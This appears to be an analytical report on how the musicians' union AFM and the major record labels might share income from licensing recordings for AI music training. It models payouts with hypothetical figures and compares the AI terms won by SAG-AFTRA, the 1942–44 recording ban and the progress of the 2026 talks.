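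The closest precedent for an AI licence may be TikTok's blanket licence, which lets the company use a whole catalogue without a separate price for each record. A label might license AI training the same way. The American Federation of Musicians says that since 2023 labels have paid the musicians' funds the same percentages for TikTok-style blanket licences as for on-demand streaming. The labels could offer those percentages for AI and point out that the union has already accepted them. The union would do much better with the 3 per cent it gets from mobile apps and cheaper game licences.

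### A hypothetical $10 million licence

Suppose a label licenses 100,000 recordings to an AI company for $10 million and sets aside 10 per cent for session players. All these figures are invented. If each recording has eight session players, the sum is:

*$10,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100,000 recordings ÷ 8 players = $1.25*

That is $10 for each recording and $1.25 for each player on it. A player would need to appear on about 390 of the licensed recordings to earn what one three-hour session pays.

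The next table keeps the 100,000 recordings and eight players but changes the fee and the players' share. The lower shares are the 2017–2020 streaming rate and the rate for mobile apps.

| Licence fee | Players get 0.36% | Players get 3% | Players get 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 4.5 cents | 37.5 cents | $1.25 |
| $50 million | 22.5 cents | $1.88 | $6.25 |
| $100 million | 45 cents | $3.75 | $12.50 |
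| $300 million | $1.35 | $11.25 | $37.50 |

The last row is an extreme case, since $300 million was roughly Suno's annual rate of revenue in February 2026. Even if Suno paid all of it to one label for these recordings, and the label passed on 10 per cent, each player would get $37.50 per recording. The actual licence fees are bound to be much lower, because Suno has other costs and several music companies to pay. The AFM alleges that the labels received "significant compensation" from Suno and Udio but does not say how much. A larger catalogue would also reduce each player's share per recording. If the $10 million covered a million recordings, that share would fall from $1.25 to 12.5 cents.

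The total matters more than the payment per recording when the union weighs licence income against lost work. The players' $1 million pool in the first example would cover wages and benefits for one musician to play about 1,700 three-hour sessions, or for eight musicians to play roughly 210. If producers used AI to replace more than about 210 of these eight-player sessions in a year, musicians as a group would be worse off, even with a 10 per cent share of an annual licence. The AFM therefore has good reason to bargain over how labels use AI in their own recordings as well as over licence income.

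Legal settlements could be worth more than licences. In Universal and Sony's second case against Suno, damages could range from $200 to $150,000 per recording. If the labels gave 10 per cent to session players and each recording had eight of them, each player would get between $2.50 and $1,875 per recording. Suno could not pay anything near the maximum from its present revenue, but even a small fraction of that maximum would exceed the licence payments in the table.

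### Equal shares

The simplest way to divide the $1 million is to give players the same amount for each licensed recording they played on. The Special Payments Fund already divides sampling payments equally among the players on the sampled record. An anonymous violinist would get as much as a bassist whose line made the song famous. Musicians who recorded constantly in the 1960s and 1970s would gain most. A musician who had played on 2,000 of the recordings would get $2,500, and if he had died, the money could go to his family.

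Each musician's share would depend on whether the label first divided the pool by recording or by player. If each recording got $10, two players on a ballad would get $5 each, while 30 players on an orchestral track would get 33 cents each. If the label instead divided the whole pool by the number of individual credits, the players on both tracks would get the same amount.

Equal shares are expensive to administer. The label would have to confirm 800,000 credits from session reports, some of them decades old. If that cost $1 per credit, it would use up four-fifths of the pool. Under the sampling rules, the fund holds back any annual payment below $25, but pays it if the musician's total reaches $25 within the next two years. Under a similar rule, a musician would need to be on at least 20 of the licensed recordings to receive a cheque in the first year, and many who had played on only a few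 would never receive one.

### Payment by influence

The label could instead pay more for recordings that more strongly influenced what users generate. Suppose an attribution method gave half the credit to 1,000 of the 100,000 recordings. Each player would get $62.50 per recording for those 1,000 and about 63 cents per recording for the rest. Musicians on distinctive or popular records would gain at the expense of those who played on more ordinary ones.

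This seems the fairest approach in principle, because it rewards the recordings that the AI company benefits from most. But the available methods often disagree and cannot separate one player from the rest of the band. They are also too expensive. At the reported $250 per song for Sony AI's method, the whole $1 million would pay to analyse 4,000 generated songs and leave nothing for musicians.

The calculation is much easier when a user chooses an existing recording, as in Udio's planned app. Session players on hits would benefit most, and those on obscure records would get little or nothing.

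### A collective fund

The third possibility is to put the money into a fund without tracing it to particular recordings. Labels already do this with most small licences. Almost all the money would reach musicians, but which musicians received it would depend on the fund.

If the $1 million went through the Special Payments Fund, the musician in the example, who earns $1,000 a year from SRLA sessions, would receive $100. This would be a worthwhile addition to that income and would take no new paperwork. The money would go to people who still make records, who are also the most likely to lose work to AI. Retired players would get nothing, even if the AI company had trained on hundreds of their recordings.

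The fund's formula has another weakness. If this musician lost all her session work to AI while everyone else's wages stayed the same, her annual payment would fall from $100 to $67, then to $40, $20, $7 and finally nothing. The people who lost the most work would soon stop receiving the money meant to compensate them, and it would go to those still working instead. The union could avoid this by basing AI payments on what musicians earned before generators became common, though newcomers would then get less.

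A pension contribution would do more for older musicians. Under the game and streaming terms, this money goes into the pension fund without being credited to individual players. It helps the fund pay pensions it has already promised, but does not increase any one musician's pension. Someone who had not recorded under the SRLA long enough to earn a pension would gain nothing.

Spending the money on health care would mainly help players who are still working. The current contribution is $30 for a musician's first session of the day, so $1 million would cover about 33,000 contributions. But the SRLA has no single health plan. According to the American Federation of Musicians, contributions go to the plans of the New York and Los Angeles branches for musicians who belong to them, and other musicians receive the money as extra pay. The union would have to decide whether to improve those two plans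 or create something for members elsewhere.

A collective fund is the most practical way to share income from training on a whole catalogue, because the individual amounts are likely to be small. Income from products that rework a recording chosen by the user can go directly to the players on it. The AFM could ask for both arrangements, and for a list of the licensed recordings so that it could check the amounts. Older players would still need separate provision, because they made many of the recordings but would gain the least from a fund based on recent wages.

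## What bargaining has won elsewhere and where these talks stand

The AFM can create a collective fund for AI income only if the labels agree to pay into it. Other unions have bargained over AI, one of them with the same four companies. They have won fairly detailed rules on copying a performer's voice or appearance, but very little on AI training.

### What singers won from the same labels

SAG-AFTRA, the singers' union, reached a deal with Universal, Sony, Warner and Hollywood Records on 6 April 2024. The *Memorandum of Agreement* (2024) sets terms until 31 December 2026. Members approved the deal with 97.69 per cent of the vote, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Contract with Groundbreaking A.I. Protections and 26.3% Compounded Wage Increase Approved*.

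The AI rules are in an appendix, SAG-AFTRA's *Artificial Intelligence Agreement*. They mostly concern the "digital voice replica", a recognisable clone of one singer's voice that a label uses instead of having the singer perform. The label must get the singer's consent before it releases a recording that features a replica. Consent must be in a separate document that describes the intended use, so a label cannot hide the consent clause in a long recording contract.

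The label generally has to ask for consent again for each project, though a whole album counts as one project. Broader consents that featured artists gave before the 2024 deal remain valid. Artists who have earned at least $7 million in royalties may also give blanket consent when they sell assets such as their publishing rights.

Featured artists' own contracts determine what they earn from a replica. A session singer gets the rate for three "sides", the contract's unit of pay, with each side roughly equal to one song. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. for Sound Recordings* (2025) describes this as the minimum for each project. On that reading, a label that cloned a backing singer for all twelve songs on an album could owe her for only three sides, a quarter of what she would earn at one side per song.

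The penalties are light. A singer who says she never consented can ask the label to stop distributing the track. If the label promptly makes a good-faith effort to stop, she can claim nothing more, even for copies already sold. Otherwise, an arbitrator can order the label to withdraw the track and pay damages, capped at its net revenue from that track.

The AFM could use the rules on dead singers as a model. The label must first try to find whoever controls the singer's rights. If it fails, the union searches too, and may then grant or refuse consent. That consent remains binding even if an heir appears later. The labels have already accepted, then, that a union can decide for a performer when nobody else can. The AFM will often face this situation with recordings from the 1950s and 1960s.

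The appendix has no rule on training and does not require a label to ask singers before it licenses their recordings to Suno. Its definition of a replica covers only a voice made "exclusively" from one singer's recordings, so the output of a generator trained on thousands of singers would probably not qualify, even if it sounded like one of them.

The memorandum does contain a rate that might apply to AI licences. When a label licenses all or much of its catalogue for "any non-traditional use at the licensee's discretion", it owes a fund for singers 0.36 per cent of its worldwide receipts from the licence, within a limit tied to US receipts. On a $10 million licence, that would be $36,000 for all the singers together. The clause does not mention AI, and a licence that allows only training may not leave the use to the licensee's discretion. But the AFM has accepted the same percentage for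 TikTok-style licences.

The labels also agreed to make streaming payments to the fund when they use an AI voice that resembles no particular person in place of singers they would have hired. The payments are the same as if a person had sung. The AFM could ask for an equivalent payment for an AI-generated string section, though the label would still save the session fees.

This rule applies only to recordings protected by US copyright, so it probably excludes tracks made entirely by AI. A related duty to report licences of such tracks for other media and to bargain over payment expires on 31 December 2026.

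### Actors, writers and film musicians

SAG-AFTRA's latest contract with the film and television studios runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists twelve AI terms, most of them about digital replicas of actors. Under these terms, a studio must:

- get an actor's consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language, for productions that start filming from July 2027;
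- pay at least the daily minimum when it uses a replica that somebody else made;
- remain responsible for the replica rules if it sells the replica, unless the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer accepts the rules;
- not use a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could have refused the work.

The strike rule would be worth copying, because without one a label could use AI to replace striking musicians. The AFM would need to extend it to all AI-generated parts, since an anonymous violinist has no recognisable replica to protect.

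SAG-AFTRA had less success with "synthetics", AI performers that do not imitate a particular person. Observers expected the union to propose that a studio using a synthetic pay what a human actor would have earned into a compensation fund. This idea was called the "Tilly tax", after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Studio sources told the trade publication TheWrap that it was a nonstarter because studios had no established use of synthetics to bargain over. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, the studios agreed instead to use a synthetic in a human role only if it brings "significant additional value", a phrase the contract does not define.

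The studio must also notify the union and bargain, a process that takes about 26 days. If they do not agree, the union can take the case to arbitration. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, said on a labour podcast that the damages could be unlimited. According to the talent agents' more cautious summary, damages will "not necessarily be limited" to a human performer's pay.

According to America's Work Force Union Podcast's *SAG-AFTRA's Crabtree-Ireland on AI Protections and Pension Merger*, Crabtree-Ireland did not seek a complete ban because a ban would not bind AI companies outside the union's contracts, and studios feared losing business to those companies. The AFM has the same problem because Suno and Udio have not signed the SRLA, so the union can limit what they do only through the labels that license music to them.

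On AI training, the actors' union won the right to notice and a meeting. If a studio is paid to let an outside company train a public, commercial AI system on its actors' performances, it must tell the union in writing. If the union asks, the studio must then meet with it, under confidentiality terms, to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". Actors cannot refuse the training, and the clause does not guarantee them any money. It also does not cover training by the studio itself or by a company it owns.

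Article 24 of the SRLA requires labels to report each recording they license, so session musicians may already have a stronger right to notice than the one actors have just won. The AFM could be worse off if it accepted the actors' clause in place of that requirement.

The AFM has one advantage over the actors, who were bargaining over synthetic performers that studios could call hypothetical. Universal and Warner have already sold training licences and been paid for them, so the labels can dispute the price but can't claim that the use is too new to discuss.

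Dalton (2026), in *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reported that members of the Writers Guild approved their own four-year contract on 24 April 2026. In its 2023 contract, the guild won rules that AI could not receive a writing credit and that studios could not force writers to use it. The guild did not win a ban on training AI on writers' scripts, but it reserved the right to argue later that such training broke the contract or the law.

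The AFM also has contracts with the studios that cover musicians who record film and television scores. AFM (2024) said that protection against AI and streaming residuals were the two core issues still unresolved after ten days of talks on those contracts. The two sides reached a deal soon afterwards without a strike.

The musicians were bargaining months after strikes by writers and actors shut down much of Hollywood. According to Written By's *Union Town*, members of the AFM's Los Angeles branch had joined the writers' picket lines, some with their instruments, and the writers' leaders supported the musicians in return. The record companies have not faced a comparable strike in recent decades, so they have less reason to fear one.

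The table compares what the labels and studios have agreed with SAG-AFTRA with what the AFM wants from the labels.

| Issue | Singers and labels, 2024 | Actors and studios, 2026 | AFM's public demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of an identifiable performer | Consent for each project, minimum pay for session singers | Consent and minimum pay in most cases | Consent, credit and pay |
| AI in place of a human performer | Streaming payments to a fund | Notice, bargaining and possible arbitration | No specific rule published |
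| Old work licensed for training | No AI rule, though a 0.36% catalogue fee might apply | Notice and a meeting | Right to refuse, credit and a share of the money |

The AFM is thus making its largest demands on AI training, where SAG-AFTRA has won the least. SAG-AFTRA has won more on voice cloning because a company that wants to clone a famous singer usually needs her cooperation, or at least her goodwill, and can ask one person. A company that licenses a million recordings for training already has the files and would have to ask a very large number of people.

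### The recording ban of 1942–44

By the early 1940s, radio stations and venues with jukeboxes were playing records where they might once have paid a band. On 1 August 1942, AFM president James Petrillo ordered members to stop making records, though they could still play concerts and live radio.

Decca settled in September 1943 and Capitol followed a month later. The two largest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, held out until November 1944, more than 27 months after the ban began. The labels agreed to pay the union a fixed amount for each record they sold, from a quarter of a cent on the cheapest to five cents on some of the most expensive. A quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record was about 0.7 per cent of the price. The money paid for free public concerts.

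The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 banned payments to funds that unions alone controlled. The AFM stopped recording again for most of 1948, and the labels then agreed to finance a fund with an independent trustee. That fund is now called the Music Performance Trust Fund.

The labels survived the first ban partly by selling songs they had rushed to record before it began and by reissuing older records. Columbia had a big hit in 1943 with "All or Nothing at All", which Frank Sinatra and Harry James's band had recorded in 1939. Singers were not AFM members, so Sinatra and others also made new records with choirs instead of orchestras.

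Both tactics would work better today. Most listening in the United States is to music more than 18 months old, so a label could earn most of its usual streaming income through a long strike. It could also keep licensing its old recordings for AI training, the practice the union would be striking over. Singers still belong to a different union, and producers can now either hire a choir or generate a backing track.

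In 1943, the AFM also benefited from competition between the labels. After Decca settled, it could record new songs with full bands while RCA Victor and Columbia could not, which pressured them to settle too. Today the four companies bargain together. Their interests in AI differ, since Universal favours closed services, Warner allows downloads and Sony has no deal with Suno or Udio, but none has publicly split from the others over musicians' pay.

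The ban won money, but radio stations kept replacing live musicians with records, and the staff orchestras gradually disappeared. An AI fund could likewise support musicians while doing little to protect their session work.

### What pressure the union can apply now

The AFM's campaign site lists the union's methods as legal action, contract talks, and cooperation with other unions and arts groups. It does not mention a strike.

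Publicity costs little, but most fans could not name the bassist on a favourite record, and few are likely to stop streaming it to support the bassist. The campaign would be stronger if famous artists joined it, because labels need their cooperation for new albums and tours.

The lawsuit adds some pressure, but even a win would not give musicians a right to refuse the use of their recordings in AI training. According to Music Business Worldwide, Universal's spokesperson complained that the union "chose this route during our collective bargaining negotiations" but still expected a "strong working relationship" with it.

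Lobbying can change what the labels have to offer, but it can also delay a contract. When SAG-AFTRA was due to renegotiate its singers' contract in 2021, the labels postponed the talks because they objected to a bill the union supported. The two sides did not settle until 2024.

A strike would put the most direct pressure on new releases. American unions can generally strike once a contract and its no-strike clause have expired, and the SRLA expired in January 2026. Session players would immediately lose their fees, while labels could record abroad, hire non-union players or rely on AI.

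A strike would do more damage if well-known bands took part, because a label can replace a violinist fairly easily but cannot release a new album by a band that refuses to record one. The SRLA also covers featured artists who play instruments, so the AFM could ask them to stop recording too.

The union has shrunk since its earlier strikes and now has 70,000 members. According to Ray's petition, that is less than a seventh of its peak size in the 1960s, but this would put the peak at about half a million, which is probably too high. The AFM has not published how many of the players the labels hire most often would refuse to work, which would be a more useful number than total membership.

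Timing could help the AFM. SAG-AFTRA's contract with the same labels expires on 31 December 2026, and its *National Board Preps for Negotiations* (2026) says the union was preparing for talks on a new one in August. If neither union has signed a new contract by January, singers and instrumentalists could pressure the labels together, which they did not do in 1942. A joint strike would prevent the labels from recording union singers without a band.

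The overlap also carries a risk, because if SAG-AFTRA settles first and accepts 0.36 per cent for AI training, the labels will ask why instrumentalists should get more. Singers would have the same problem if the AFM accepted a low rate first. The two unions would do better to agree on a minimum rate before either signs, though neither has announced such a plan.

The studios wanted stability, so they proposed a contract of four years instead of the usual three. SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) says the union agreed only after the studios had made the extra year worthwhile. Of the actors who voted, 91.42 per cent approved the deal. But turnout was only 19.3 per cent, and the union cannot strike over synthetics until 2030, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*.

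A four-year agreement is long for AI music, where Suno and Udio were both sued, signed licences and changed their products within about two years. A shorter SRLA, or a right to reopen only the AI terms, would let the AFM revise a price that turned out to be too low. The singers' appendix requires labels only to discuss their use of AI with the union, in meetings held up to twice a year.

### The talks since July

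The two sides had exchanged proposals on AI pay by the 21 July hearing, according to Warner's lawyer. This is the best public evidence of progress, because it means the labels were discussing payment as well as fighting it in court. Neither side has published its proposal, so outsiders do not know whether the dispute is over a percentage, consent or whether to pay for the first licences.

They scheduled more sessions for the week of 3 August, the same week in which Universal asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit.

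The August sessions evidently did not settle the AI terms, since the union launched a campaign for all three of its demands in October and planned to resume talks on 3 November. As of 5 December 2026, neither the AFM nor the labels appear to have announced an agreement, a breakdown or a strike vote. SAG-AFTRA does not appear to have announced a new contract with the labels either.

The silence does not mean that the November talks failed, because negotiators often keep terms private until a union's leaders have reviewed them. When SAG-AFTRA reached a separate deal with Netflix in November, for example, it withheld the details until its national board could vote (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Reaches Tentative Deal With Netflix on Stand-Alone Contract*). The AFM would also have to put any SRLA deal to a vote of the musicians it covers.

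Until then, delay probably hurts the musicians more than the labels. Players continue to work at rates set in February 2025, and the labels can keep licensing old recordings while they dispute whether they owe anything for them. US labour law generally requires employers to keep the old terms in place while bargaining continues. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, however, the labels could put their final offer into effect without the union's agreement, and the AFM would have to accept those terms for the time being or strike.
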